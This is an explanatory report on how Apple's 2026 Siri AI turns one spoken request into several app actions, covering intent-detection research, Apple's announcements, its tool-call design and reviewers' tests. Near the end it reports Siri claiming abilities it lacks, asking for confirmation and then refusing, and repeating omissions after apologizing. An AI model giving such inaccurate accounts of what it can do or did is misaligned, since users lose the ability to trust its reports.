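Li and Zhu (2026), in *A Generative Model for Joint Multiple Intent Detection and Slot Filling*, used BART, an early language model. Their system writes out a list of the intents, followed by each detail and its position in the sentence, instead of choosing from a set of categories. The list can be as long as the request requires. The system got 53.4% of MixATIS sentences and 87.4% of MixSNIPS sentences completely right, compared with 43.5% and 75.4% for the best earlier system they tested.

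The researchers also criticized the two datasets because joining sentences at random produces requests that nobody would say. One example is a request to add the singer Sara Hickman to a playlist "and then will the weather be stormy in aurora." For new versions of the datasets, they kept only pairs in which a language model judged that the second sentence could plausibly follow the first. Their system was more accurate on these versions, at 71.5% and 91.5%, and its accuracy fell less as the number of intents grew. When commands are related, each seems to help the software interpret the other.

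The criticism is fair, but unrelated commands are less artificial than it suggests. Bloomberg's own example, with the weather, an appointment and a message, is hardly more coherent than the one about Sara Hickman. A more important weakness is that all these datasets join sentences that were already complete. They contain nothing like "remind me when 5 are left," where the second half's meaning depends on the first. They also test only whether software labels a sentence correctly, not whether it then does what the user asked.

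These scores are now mostly of historical interest. BART is small and old by 2026 standards, and current large language models don't need a fixed set of intents with thousands of labeled examples for each. They can take a description of the available actions and generate a tool call for each one the request needs. They can also infer that "when 5 are left" means 25 minutes from now. In June 2026, Apple (2026) introduced Siri AI as "an entirely new version of Siri," and the software no longer had to fit each request into one intent.

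## What did Apple announce and release after the report?

Apple announced the rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, on June 8, 2026, ten weeks after Bloomberg's report, and released it to the public as a beta on September 14. In June it promised that Siri would get things done across apps, but it did not state in either of its two main press releases that a user could give several commands in one request. Apple came closer to saying so in an example it published in September and in the tools it gave developers in November.

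### What Apple said in June

In its press release on the new assistant, Apple wrote that Siri AI "lets users get things done across apps" and gave the example of "editing and sharing a set of photos". This closely resembles Gurman's photo example, and the second command again depends on the first. But Apple's wording does not specify whether the user would give both commands in one request ("Brighten these photos and send them to Anna") or make two separate requests ("Brighten these photos," followed by "Now send them to Anna").

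The phrase "across apps" also doesn't show whether Siri can handle several commands in one request. Apple used almost the same words in 2024, when Gurman's sources expected Siri to take one command at a time.

In another of Apple's June examples, a user who gets a text about a potluck can brainstorm with Siri about what to bring "and then add a recipe to the Notes app". This is clearly a conversation with follow-up requests, because the user needs to hear the suggestions before choosing a recipe. Apple gave far more space to conversation than to combined commands, describing follow-up questions to almost any answer and a separate app for returning to old exchanges. It may have seen little reason to advertise combined commands when users could make follow-up requests instead.

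Apple's broader conference announcement, *WWDC26* (2026), says Siri AI has "even more systemwide app actions" but adds no example of a combined request. Neither release includes a request that joins unrelated commands, as Gurman's example did with the weather, an appointment and a message.

Apple's engineers said a little more in a question-and-answer session for developers at the conference, which Apple (2026) published with a transcript. One developer asked whether an app could direct other apps itself. An engineer replied that Apple now had a "system orchestrator", the software that connects a request to models, personal data and app actions. The engineer said it could take actions from many different apps. The engineers later explained that a large language model processes what the user says, so people no longer have to phrase commands in a particular way. The model interprets the request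 and can "pick the right action".

That answer used the singular "action", much as Niemeyer described one schema per request in 2024, but it was a spoken reply to a question about conversations and doesn't show that Siri can pick only one action. In *App Intents*, a post on Apple's developer site, another developer asked how Siri AI would "chain multiple intents to fulfill a compound natural-language request". The developer assumed that Siri could do this, which suggests that Apple's announcements hadn't explained the details.

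### The example from September

Apple was more specific when it released Siri AI. In its September 14 statement, quoted in the blog post *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)* (Tsai, 2026), Apple repeated the photo example and added one about sports. Someone looking at their favorite team's website can have Siri look up every upcoming home game "and add them directly to their calendar".

As Apple phrased it, that is one request with two commands. Siri has to find the games before it can add them, and it has to carry over several dates and times. The request could also be read as a single command, since the user only wants the games in the calendar and finding them is a step toward that. Gurman's photo example could be read the same way, because people rarely ask for a photo to be retrieved and edited unless they want to do something with it.

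None of the examples that Tsai quotes combines unrelated commands. Apple may have left out such requests because Siri handled them badly, or because asking for a weather forecast and a calendar entry would not make an interesting advertisement. Reports from people who tried the released software are better evidence of how well Siri handles them.

Apple also said that at launch, users could text a friend in WhatsApp or play a book on Audible through Siri. Drafting an email in Microsoft Outlook, searching for homework in the note-taking app Notability and adding a restaurant to the travel app Tripsy would come "soon". The missing features matter more when commands depend on each other, because if Siri can't draft an email in Outlook, it also can't put the result of an earlier command into one.

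### Who can use it

Developers could test Siri AI from June 8 on the iPhone, iPad, Mac and Vision Pro headset, with the Apple Watch to follow. At its product event on September 9, Apple confirmed that the public would get the English version first and five more languages in October, 9to5Mac reported. Apple says it released the new operating systems and Siri AI on September 14. The assistant kept its beta label, according to iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context, Onscreen Awareness* (2026). Gurman had predicted this before the conference.

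Installing iOS 27 is not enough to get Siri AI. Apple ran speed tests of iOS 27 on an iPhone 11 Pro Max, a phone from 2019, but the assistant needs much newer hardware:

- **iPhone:** iPhone 15 Pro, iPhone 15 Pro Max, and every model from the iPhone 16 on
- **iPad:** iPad mini with the A17 Pro chip, and iPads with an M1 chip or later
- **Mac:** Macs with an M1 chip or later, and the MacBook Neo
- **Apple Watch:** Series 9 or later, Ultra 2 or later, and SE 3, with a supported iPhone nearby
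- **Apple Vision Pro**

This list comes from *WWDC26*. Apple's separate release about Siri AI starts with the Apple Watch Series 10 and doesn't name the MacBook Neo. The *WWDC26* list includes every iPhone covered by the $250 million settlement, so buyers who claim money for the missing Siri can now use a version of it if they still have the phone.

Some recent devices also run a more powerful model, including the iPhone Air, the iPhone 17 Pro and Macs with an M3 chip and at least 12 GB of memory. Apple says the model's benefits include more expressive voices and more accurate dictation. Apple does not mention combined commands, so iPhone 15 Pro owners have no particular reason to think they are missing that ability.

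Heavy users may also run into daily limits. Apple said in June that some Apple Intelligence features, including image generation, have these limits because they rely on large models on its servers. Most paid iCloud+ storage plans raise the limits. The second beta of iOS 27.3 added daily limits tied to the different iCloud+ plans, according to *What's New in iOS 27.3 Beta 2* (Levytam, 2026). Apple did not explain in its June announcement whether ordinary Siri requests count towards a limit, or whether a request with three commands would count once or three times.

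### Languages

Siri AI worked only in English for its first six weeks. On October 26, Apple released the 27.2 updates, which added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. EconoTimes' *Apple Adds Five Languages to Siri AI Beta Through 27.2 Updates* (2026) reported that Apple classed these as beta versions too. According to an Apple statement quoted in Tsai's *Siri AI Adds Languages* (2026), traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese were due by the end of the year.

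Siri also has to interpret combined commands correctly in each new language. Like English with "and", other languages have ambiguous ways of joining commands. Japanese, for example, usually links clauses by changing the form of the verb instead of adding a separate word for "and". A large language model should handle these differences better than rules written for English, but good results in English don't guarantee equally good results in other languages.

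### The European Union and China

People in the EU can use Siri AI on a Mac or Vision Pro, but not on an iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch. Apple announced this the same day it announced the assistant, and blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law meant to keep the largest technology companies from shutting out competitors.

Apple gave its reasons for the delay in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026). It argued that under regulators' interpretation of the law, launching Siri AI would require it to give any other company's assistant direct access to users' private data and control over their apps. It said those assistants could then read and send messages, make purchases and open files without the user's continuing oversight. Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent to let other assistants safely use the same features as Siri. It wanted to launch Siri AI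 first and introduce the intermediary over 18 months. Apple said the European Commission rejected this and every other proposal the company made.

This is Apple's account of the dispute, and "extreme interpretation" is its description of the regulators' position. The risk Apple describes is real, since an assistant that can act in every app can do a lot of damage if someone hijacks it. But the same access makes an assistant good at combined commands. In a review that Tsai quotes, Federico Viticci of the Apple news site MacStories wrote that Siri AI can do things in apps that no other company's agent can. A regulator could reasonably see that as an advantage Apple has given itself, and 18 months as a long head start.

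Apple's tone toward EU regulators had softened by October. In June, Federighi had accused them of a "refusal to engage constructively", but in its October statement about languages, Apple wrote that it was "working constructively with the EU" to find a way forward. Siri AI was still unavailable on EU iPhones, and Apple had given no launch date in June. Developers in the EU also cannot test Siri AI in their iPhone and iPad apps.

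Apple gave much less explanation for China. It said in June that Siri AI and the other new Apple Intelligence features would not be available there "while Apple works through regulatory requirements". Apple's newsroom headlines from September 9 to November 13 include no launch in China. The planned support for traditional Chinese doesn't imply a launch there, because mainland China uses simplified characters.

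### iOS 27.3

Apple began testing iOS 27.3 with developers on November 3. MacRumors' *Everything New in the iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026) called it the biggest update to iOS 27 since September, and Pandey's *iOS 27.3 beta 1* (2026) reported that the update gives Siri more control across apps.

The main change is in which apps can work with Siri AI. In June, Apple's engineers had told developers that an app could work fully with it only if the app's actions matched one of Apple's standard schemas. The developer of a time-tracking app complained that neither the timer schemas nor the calendar schemas quite fit. The engineers suggested using whichever schemas came close, or setting up a fixed phrase for an important action.

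Another option they mentioned was a general search schema. If a user asks to order a bicycle from a marketplace app, Siri opens the app's search, and the user completes the order there. This is useful for a single command but awkward in a combined request, because Siri can't, for example, text someone the delivery date of an order the user hasn't completed.

iOS 27.3 lets developers design their own actions for Siri. Apple gives the examples of checking a delivery, booking a reservation and placing an order in its announcement, quoted in *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (Tsai, 2026). Apple also introduced "skills", which let developers teach Siri AI "how to combine several actions into a single experience" and which Apple says are for "complex requests".

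A skill is a set of written instructions that a developer includes with an app and that Siri can read when a longer task requires them. For example, a travel app's skill might have Siri look up the existing booking, check other trains and ask the user to choose before changing anything. Viticci found three skills by Apple in the first beta, including one for selecting and editing text in Notes.

The statement about skills is Apple's clearest description of Siri carrying out several actions for one request, but it doesn't quite match Bloomberg's report, which was about several commands in one request. Rebooking a train is one command, even if it takes many actions. A skill resembles a shortcut that the developer has written in advance, but Siri has more room to adapt it. Someone who asks for the weather, an appointment and a message needs Siri to recognize three separate commands, and instructions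 from one app don't obviously help with that.

In many cases, users will no longer have to name the app, Benjamin Mayo of 9to5Mac wrote in a passage that Tsai quotes. During a ride, for example, they can say "change the ride address" and Siri will find the right app. This smaller change may help more with everyday requests. It would also be tiresome to name an app for every command in a request with three.

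Developers were mostly pleased, and one, Greg Pierce, had not expected the change before Apple's next conference. At the June session, someone had asked why Apple used fixed schemas instead of written skills like those that work with other companies' models, and five months later Apple supported both.

### What is due in 2027

Developers can already test their new Siri actions and skills internally, but they can't submit apps that use them to the App Store until spring, according to *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026). Users will therefore have to wait for these abilities in other companies' apps even if iOS 27.3 arrives sooner. On November 22, *5 iOS 27.3 changes coming to your Apple devices by 2027* (Espósito, 2026) listed improvements to Siri AI among the changes coming in the update.

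Apple's own apps may follow a similar schedule. AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026) reported on November 8 that Siri could already handle some tasks for people testing iOS 27.3, and that Apple was exploring ways to make it more useful and keep up with rival AI apps. The spring date is uncertain because it comes from this report rather than an Apple announcement, "exploring" is less definite than the headline, and Apple has missed firmer dates for Siri before.

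## How does the new Siri turn one request into several actions?

Siri AI uses a large language model that can call for as many actions as a request needs, whereas the older Siri had to fit each request to one intent and its slots. The model receives descriptions of the available actions, picks one or more, fills in the details and uses the results to decide what to do next. Apple has described the parts of this system in press releases, technical posts and developer talks. It has not published a complete account of how they handle a request with several commands, so outsiders have to infer some of the steps.

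### How tool calls work

A language model on its own only produces text, so it can't set a timer or send a message. Developers therefore connect it to tools, pieces of ordinary software that each perform one kind of action. Apple's *Secure your app*, a talk from the June 2026 conference, explains the method with an invented social network for tea drinkers. One of its tools has a name, a description ("Orders a particular quantity of a tea from the store") and a list of arguments, the details the tool needs to run. The model uses this information to tell what the tool is for and how to call it, and separate code places the order.

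A request then goes through a loop:

1. The software sends the model the user's request, general instructions, any useful context and the descriptions of the tools.
2. The model answers with a tool call, which names a tool and gives values for its arguments.
3. Another piece of software, the executor, runs the tool.
4. The result goes back to the model, which either makes another call or writes the final answer.

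The tea network's new feature, "Organize a tea party", has to check the user's calendar for a good time, choose guests and teas from friends' profiles, and order the teas. The model can choose each step after it gets the result of the last one, so the developer doesn't have to set the sequence in advance, as someone making a shortcut would.

This suits combined requests because the model can make several calls for one request. For "Set a timer for ten minutes and tell me tomorrow's weather," it can call a timer tool with a length of ten minutes and a weather tool with tomorrow's date. No earlier step has to split the sentence at "and". A capable model will also normally treat "Ebony and Ivory" as one song title, because its training text contains many examples of how people use "and".

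Apple presented the loop mainly to developers who want to build their own assistants with its models. But in the same talk it said that an app's action "becomes available as a tool to the Siri model" once the developer describes it in Apple's standard format. The model then selects which action to call and sets its arguments. Apple has therefore confirmed that Siri AI uses tool calls, but not that it uses exactly this loop.

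### Which commands can run together

Independent commands can run at the same time. Many language models can produce several tool calls in one answer, so the software could fetch the forecast, create the appointment and send the message at once, then give the model all three results. If one command depends on the result of another, the model can't complete the second call until it has the first result.

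Batching independent commands shortens the user's wait. Suppose, for illustration, that the model takes one second each time it runs and each action takes half a second. Three independent commands in one batch take 2.5 seconds, with one second to write the calls, half a second to run the actions at the same time, and one second to write the answer. Run one after another, they take 5.5 seconds because the model has to run four times. Gurman's photo example would take 5.5 seconds either way, because its three commands are dependent and can't be batched.

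Some commands seem to depend on each other but can run together. In the MacRumors readers' joke about the timer and the reminder, the model can calculate the reminder's due time from the sentence alone, so it could write both calls at once without waiting for the timer to start.

The model also has to call tools in the right order when the order matters. In the conference question-and-answer session, an Apple engineer warned developers that a model won't always do this, for example when the user must sign in first. Apple gives developers testing software that checks whether a model called the right tools, in the right order and with the right values.

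Apple has not said whether Siri runs independent commands at the same time. The simplified loop in *Secure your app* has one action per round, but elsewhere in the talk the speaker mentions a model executing "one or multiple actions".

### The parts of Apple's system

The system orchestrator connects the other components. At a briefing reported in TechRadar's *This is how Apple built 'a Siri that’s profoundly more capable'* (2026), Apple's executives explained that speech recognition first turns the user's speech into text. The orchestrator then builds a prompt, the text that the model receives, and the system chooses between a model on the device and one on a server. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes the orchestrator as a layer that coordinates the data flowing between the search index, the information on the screen and the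 tools in apps. The orchestrator is therefore separate from the language model and controls much of what the model can use.

Siri gets personal information from the index of Spotlight, Apple's search feature. The index covers content from Mail, Messages, Calendar and other apps that contribute to it. Siri can search it by meaning as well as by exact words. In Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* (2026), a user asks for messages from a friend "about movies", and Siri finds the ones that mention movie titles.

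The App Toolbox supplies the actions by identifying which app tools might be useful for a request, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27*. Narrowing down the tools first is useful because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. In the versions Apple offers developers, the limit is 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the on-device model and about 32,000 for the server model. If each tool description took 100 tokens, 40 of them would nearly reach the on-device model's limit and leave almost no room for the request. Apple has not explained how the toolbox selects tools. A request with three unrelated commands may need tools from three apps, and the model can't call a tool that the toolbox has left out.

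Both the index and the toolbox work entirely on the device, according to Apple.

Through App Intents, developers describe two kinds of thing to this system:

- **Entities** are the app's content, such as a contact, a photo or a calendar event. An entity schema tells Siri what kind of thing it is and which properties it has.
- **Intents** are the actions the app offers, such as sending a message. An intent schema tells Siri what the action does and which details it needs.

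"Intent" here has a different meaning than in the older Siri, where it was a category of command. Developers who use an intent schema don't have to list the phrases that trigger it. They also won't need to change their code as Siri improves or learns new languages, according to Apple's *What's new in iOS 27*.

Apple groups schemas into domains. Apple's *App schema domains* lists 13 that work with Siri, including Maps, Messages, Calendar, Clock, Mail and Photos. Another eight, including those for spreadsheets, web browsers and journals, work only in the Shortcuts app.

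### The models and Google's part in them

Apple has five new models, two that run on the device and three on servers. The smaller on-device model, AFM 3 Core, has 3 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, which lets it run on Apple's more powerful recent devices. On the servers, AFM 3 Cloud is the general-purpose language model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro is the most capable, and a third model generates images.

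Cloud Pro is the most likely to handle difficult combined requests, because Apple says it powers the "most demanding use cases, like agentic tool use and complex reasoning". "Agentic tool use" means working through a task with tool calls, as in the loop above. Apple has not said how hard a request has to be before Siri sends it to Cloud Pro, and a request for a timer and a weather forecast might not be hard enough.

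Apple's evaluations don't show how well any of these models handles combined commands. Human graders were about 10 percent more satisfied with Cloud Pro's text answers than with AFM 3 Cloud's. Apple's post also covers image understanding, voices and dictation, but it gives no score for choosing the right tools or calling them in the right order.

The server models run on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for requests too demanding for a phone or computer. Apple says it doesn't store users' personal data there and that nobody, including Apple, can see it. Until 2026 the system ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centers, but Cloud Pro needs Nvidia chips in Google's data centers. Apple says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it still controls the software there and that its devices will trust only software it has approved.

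This division between device and server matters most for dependent commands. If the model is on a server while the index and the toolbox are on the phone, the phone has to send the model the relevant information, receive a tool call, run the action and send back the result. Apple has not described the exchange in this detail, but it follows from where the parts are. In the photo example, the model would have to run at least four times if each result goes back to it. A poor connection could therefore interrupt a request after Siri has carried out the first command.

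Google helped build the models. In January 2026, the two companies announced a multi-year collaboration to base Apple's AI systems on Google's Gemini model, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Apple says it used "the technologies behind" the Gemini models. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* says more specifically that Apple's models were "distilled" from unidentified Gemini models. Distillation means training one model on the output of another, usually larger one.

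Craig Federighi said that Apple uses "none of the models that Google deploys to its customers", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). Apple also doesn't use code from the Gemini app or rely on Google Search as the foundation for Siri's knowledge, 9to5Mac reported. TechRadar saw a diagram at the briefing that marked every model as jointly developed and most of the surrounding software as Apple's alone. Google's technology probably contributes much to how well Siri interprets a complicated sentence, but Apple and the developers of each app determine which actions Siri can then perform.

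### One request from start to finish

"Get directions to the restaurant and send them to Anna" is close to the example MacRumors used in March. Apple has not published a walkthrough of this request, but its documents cover most of the steps.

| Step | What the software does | What Apple's documents support |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the request | Turns speech into text, builds a prompt and chooses a model | Apple describes this step |
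| Identify the restaurant | Uses the screen, the conversation or the Spotlight index | Apple describes all three sources, but not how Siri chooses between them |
| Get the route | Calls an action in a maps app | Apple lists Maps as a domain; what the action returns is an inference |
| Identify Anna | Matches the name to a contact | Apple describes this step |
| Write the message | Puts the directions into it | An inference from how Apple passes content between apps |
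| Confirm | Asks the user if the action seems risky | Apple describes the system, but not its verdict on this request |
| Send | Runs the messaging app's send action | Apple describes this step |

"The restaurant" could mean the one on the screen, one the user has just discussed with Siri, or one a friend suggested by text. Apple says Siri can find a restaurant recommendation in a user's messages, and MacRumors gives a similar example, asking for directions to "that place I was supposed to meet Eric tomorrow". The choice is harder if the screen shows one restaurant and a recent message mentions another. Siri could ask which one the user means, but Apple has not said when it would.

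The word "directions" is also ambiguous. A route from the user's location won't help Anna much if she is coming from somewhere else. A link to the restaurant that gives her directions from wherever she is would be more useful, and Siri would hardly need to work out a route. Apple's talks mention starting navigation and adding a stop to a journey, but they don't show what Siri would pass to a messaging app.

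There is better evidence that Siri can use one result in the next step. In an Apple demonstration, a user with an upcoming event asks, "How long will it take to drive there?" Siri finds the event's location and then estimates the driving time. This is a single command, but the second action needs the result of the first, as with the directions.

Siri has to match the name "Anna" to a contact. In a talk on advanced App Intents features, Apple (2026) explained that Siri may ask the user to choose from a list if several contacts have similar names. Siri can also learn which app the user prefers for messaging a particular person, provided the app notifies the system of messages the user sends in it. Siri doesn't need the route to identify Anna, so it could match her name first or while the maps app is working.

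The directions then have to get into the message, probably in one of two ways. Apple lets apps specify how other apps can use their content, and one of its examples is "text my wife her plane ticket". The maps app could export a place or a route in the same way. Alternatively, since the model sets the arguments for each call, it could write a link or an address into the message. The first method seems safer because the model doesn't have to copy a long link correctly.

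Before sending the message, the system assesses the risk based on the type of action and the current situation, Apple says, and asks the user to confirm if the risk is high. Riskier actions include deleting things, sending data out and changing shared content. A message to Anna sends data out, so Siri might well ask for confirmation. But in Apple's talk on app schemas, Siri sends a message to a contact called Glow without opening the app, and the speaker doesn't mention a confirmation.

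Apple has at least prepared for the possibility that one request will need several actions. If a developer gives Siri an action for sending messages but none for drafting them, the app won't build in Apple's programming software. Apple says Siri needs the drafting action especially when it has to ask for confirmation. After sending the message, the app returns it to the system as an entity, which a later command could refer to.

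### Why Siri can use only declared actions

Siri can take an action in an app only if the developer has declared it through App Intents, and the same applies to Apple's own apps and system settings. bzamayo's *The New Siri AI*, a blog post from the summer 2026 beta period, describes Siri as fairly reliable at finding and using the right action when one exists. When none does, Siri says it can't do the task and often lists the steps for doing it by hand. Siri can view a snapshot of the screen, but in that beta version it couldn't press the buttons.

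The post contrasts this with Claude and Codex, the AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, which can move the mouse and run commands on a Mac until the job is done. An agent that controls the screen looks at a screenshot, works out where to click, clicks and looks again. It can use apps whose developers did nothing to support it. But a simple task may take many clicks, and an unexpected pop-up or a redesigned menu can cause mistakes.

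A declared action needs only one call, doesn't depend on the app's layout and can often run without opening the app. The system also has a description of what the action does before running it, so it can more easily ask for confirmation at the right time. Apple's engineers gave this as one reason for fixed schemas, with sending money as the example. They also wanted similar apps to respond to Siri in the same way, and schemas make it easier to support more languages.

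For short combinations of everyday commands, Siri's access to apps may well matter more than the quality of its models, which Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, considers subpar compared with the competition. For example, adding an appointment and texting a friend requires access to the calendar and messaging apps but little reasoning.

The limit affects combined requests more than single commands, because one missing action can make the whole request fail. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one developer pointed out that a hiking app from Apple's sample code doesn't fit any of the domains. A user could not ask Siri to compare routes or pick a trail in that app. "Pick an easy trail and send it to Anna" would therefore fail at the first command, even though Siri can send messages.

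An Apple engineer wrote in *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence* that developers without a suitable schema could fall back on fixed phrases for up to ten actions. In *Does Siri AI work with app Intents that don't fit any Schemas?*, an Apple support engineer said that Siri would also recognize similar wording, but another developer disagreed, saying the phrases still had to be exact. If the developer was right, users could not easily combine one of these phrases with other commands in a longer sentence.

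It was also unclear how much Siri could do with content that had no matching schema. Participants in the hiking thread understood from Apple's engineers that Siri could find such content but not act on it. However, in *Guidance Needed on App Entities, Intents, and the New Siri*, a developer who had added a travel app's landmarks to the index found that they appeared in the device's search results but not in conversations with Siri. The developer tested this during the beta period, so the released version may behave differently.

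One developer in the hiking thread suggested a workaround but had not tested it. An app could include its own AI agent and present it to Siri as someone to message. Siri could then message the agent to ask for a trail, and would not need an action for picking one. But Siri might get back only a written reply, without a trail it could pass to another app, which would be a problem for combined requests.

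### What Apple leaves open

Apple's documents explain how Siri blocks a single action but not what happens to the rest of the request. If the user declines to confirm an action, it doesn't run. In an assistant that a developer builds with Apple's models, the loop then continues, so the model can try something else or explain the problem. Siri may work the same way, but Apple has not said so.

The best response to a failure depends on how the commands relate to each other. If Siri can't get the weather, it should still create the appointment and send the message. If it can't find the restaurant, it should not send Anna a message without directions. A request to move a meeting and text everyone the new time is harder to handle. If the text fails after Siri has moved the meeting, Siri could try the text again, move the meeting back or tell the user what went wrong. Apple has not published a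 rule for choosing among these options.

An app can also interrupt a combined request by asking the user a question. Apple advises developers to ask questions sparingly, but in its sample music app, a user who starts a timer while another is running has to name the new one. With an app like that, "Set timers for five and ten minutes" could stop halfway until the user answers. Apple doesn't explain whether Siri would continue with any other commands while it waits.

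Slow actions raise a similar problem. The developer who asked in *App Intents* how Siri chains actions also asked how an app should handle one that takes minutes to return a result, and the thread shows no reply. Siri could carry out unrelated commands while the slow action runs, but a command that needs its result would have to wait, and Apple has not said how long Siri would keep the request open.

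A locked phone also complicates requests with several commands, because some actions require the user to unlock it first. Someone cooking might ask Siri to start a timer and delete a photo. Siri could start the timer immediately and ask the user to unlock the phone before deleting the photo, or it could wait for the user to unlock the phone before doing either, which would start the timer late.

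## How well does the released Siri handle several commands at once?

Testers found that Siri AI could take several commands of the same kind in one request, such as setting a few timers or adding a list of games to the calendar. It did worse when one command needed the result of another. In July, a beta could not fetch a screenshot and then put a frame around it. Reviewers mostly tested single commands and follow-up requests, and they tried combined requests mostly on betas, so how well the released version handles them is still fairly uncertain.

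### The tests

David Pogue, a technology journalist, tried 125 requests on the version that Apple released in September. Later that month, he published a log of requests from a busy 24 hours of travel in *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (2026). The podcaster podfeet described using the released version in October, often on long walks, in *Siri Successes and Failures* (2026).

The other main tests date from the summer. Cult of Mac's *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple’s claims* (2026) repeats Apple's keynote demonstrations on the first developer beta. The Verge tried the assistant in June, and OODA Loop's *I tried Siri AI, and so far it actually works* reprints part of The Verge's review. Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better* compares the old and new versions on everyday tasks. In MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, Viticci describes a month of using the beta.

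| What the request tests | Request | Tester and version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent commands of one kind | Set several timers | MacStories, July beta | Often worked |
| Dependent commands | Get the latest screenshot and frame it with a shortcut | MacStories, July beta | Wrong screenshot, no frame |
| Dependent commands | Get the latest screenshot and copy it to the clipboard | MacStories, July beta | Asked for confirmation, then refused |
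| One action repeated | Add the dates in an email or on a flyer to the calendar | The Verge, via OODA Loop, June beta | Worked |
| One action repeated | "Make a new list in Reminders with everything I'll need" | Cult of Mac, June beta | Made the list, but left out ingredients |
| Follow-up request | Turn on two alarms that Siri had just mentioned | Techlicious, summer beta | Worked |
| Follow-up request | "Remind me to sign up when the lottery opens" | Cult of Mac, June beta | Worked |
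| Single command | "Send this to Nicki" (a photo) | Pogue, September release | Worked |
| Single command | Send a Telegram message | podfeet, October release | Usually worked, sometimes refused |

Apple kept changing the software over the summer, so some of the beta results may be out of date. Viticci, for example, had trouble using Siri with the Reminders app until the third beta. The single commands in the last two rows show how reliable the parts of the reported feature are in the released version, but they don't test the feature itself.

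### Independent commands

Viticci found that the new Siri could "often" carry out several commands given together, for example when asked to start more than one timer. This is an improvement on the old Siri, which told one HomePod owner it could set only one timer at a time. "Often" suggests it sometimes failed, but Viticci doesn't give the wording of the requests or say how many of them worked.

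Setting several timers is also about the easiest combination of commands. They all use the same action in the same app and differ only in a number, so the model can repeat the same tool call with a new value. Gurman's example, which combines the weather, an appointment and a message, needs different tools and details for each command. Success with timers shows that Siri AI can take more than one action per request, but it is weak evidence that Siri AI can handle three unrelated commands.

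Two days after Apple's announcement, MacRumors made a broader claim in *Hands-On With iOS 27's Siri AI* (2026), writing that Siri "can do multiple tasks that are included in the same request". That would cover Gurman's example, but MacRumors didn't mention a particular request or its result. The sentence comes right after examples that closely match Apple's own, such as editing and sharing photos, so MacRumors may have been describing what Siri was supposed to do.

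Problems with single commands in the released version suggest where a mixed request might go wrong. podfeet regularly asks Siri to send Telegram messages and to set reminders that go off on arriving home. Both usually work, but Siri sometimes says that it can't send a Telegram, or that the user must unlock the iPhone before it can create the reminder. podfeet could find no pattern in the second problem and was wearing an unlocked Apple Watch each time.

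Someone who asked for the weather, a reminder and a Telegram message in one sentence could run into either problem, even if Siri separated the three commands correctly. The user might think Siri had failed to handle several commands at once, even though the Telegram request would also have failed on its own.

### Dependent commands

The screenshot test is close to Gurman's example of finding a photo, editing it and sending it. Viticci asked Siri to get the latest screenshot from the Photos app and frame it with Apple Frames, Viticci's own shortcut for putting a picture of a device around a screenshot. Siri picked the wrong screenshot, then said it couldn't do the rest. Viticci concluded that Siri "couldn't perform two actions sequentially".

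That may be right, but the test doesn't isolate the cause. Siri had already made a mistake in the first command, which was to find the newest screenshot. The second command required it to pass an image to a user-made shortcut, which may be harder than using one of Apple's own editing actions. Siri's explanation doesn't help much either, because according to the same column it "hallucinates abilities it doesn't have", so it may also be wrong about what it can't do.

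Viticci then gave Siri a simpler task, copying the screenshot to the clipboard. Siri asked for confirmation, then said it couldn't do it. This is worse for the user than an immediate refusal, because a request for confirmation implies that the action will happen once they agree.

Siri can combine several steps when it only has to produce an answer. Pogue asked the released version for the driving time from home to Providence with a stop in Middletown. Siri gave 3 hours and 9 minutes for the first leg and 1 hour and 47 minutes for the second, and correctly added them to get 4 hours and 56 minutes. To do this, it had to identify the home location and split the trip in two before adding the times.

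In Viticci's best example, also about a drive, Viticci was looking at a route in Apple Maps and typed a long request, partly in Italian, to avoid the mountains between Gaeta and Rome and stay on the motorway as much as possible. Siri suggested joining the motorway near Cassino or farther south, near Capua, and created a multi-step route that opened in Maps, and Viticci called it perfect.

In both cases, Siri used one piece of information to find another. The photo example requires it to carry an object from one action to the next and change something along the way. The screenshot test is better evidence of whether Siri can do that, and Siri failed it. But one failure in a beta, on an unusual shortcut, isn't enough to tell whether the released Siri can do this, and neither are reviews that praise its answers.

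Pogue's log shows some parts of the photo example working separately. After a restaurant server photographed Pogue and his wife, Pogue said, "Send this to Nicki," and Siri sent the photo. Siri had to work out which photo "this" meant and who Nicki was.

Finding an older photo was less reliable. Siri couldn't find one of Pogue with Apple's Tim Cook, apparently because Cook was not a named person in Pogue's photo library. It found photos taken at Apple Park, the company's headquarters, when Pogue asked for those instead. Pogue had asked only for the photo, so he could try different words. If he had also asked Siri to brighten the photo and send it, the request would have failed at the first step, or Siri might have sent the wrong picture.

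### One action repeated many times

The Verge's review was enthusiastic about Siri's ability to take a list of soccer games or themed school days from an email or a badly formatted flyer and add it to the calendar. According to the passage that OODA Loop reprinted, Siri could "finally" do this in one go.

The Verge's test is nearly the same as Apple's September example with a team's home games, since both require Siri to create a separate calendar entry for each event. The result makes Apple's example believable, even though it comes from a beta three months older. It also shows that Siri can use information it has just read to carry out an action, which is part of what dependent commands require.

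Repeating an action is easier than combining different ones, because every entry needs the same details (a title, a date and a time). The completeness and accuracy of the list matter more. In Cult of Mac's test, Siri had suggested dishes for a party inspired by a baseball game, and the tester asked for a Reminders list of everything needed to make them. Siri created the list, but it included ground beef for the chili and none of the other ingredients, such as beans, tomato sauce or onions. It also left out quantities.

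Viticci had related trouble with existing lists. When asked for overdue reminders, Siri left some out. It apologized when Viticci objected, then left some out again. When the Reminders and Calendar apps were linked, it also showed tasks due that day twice.

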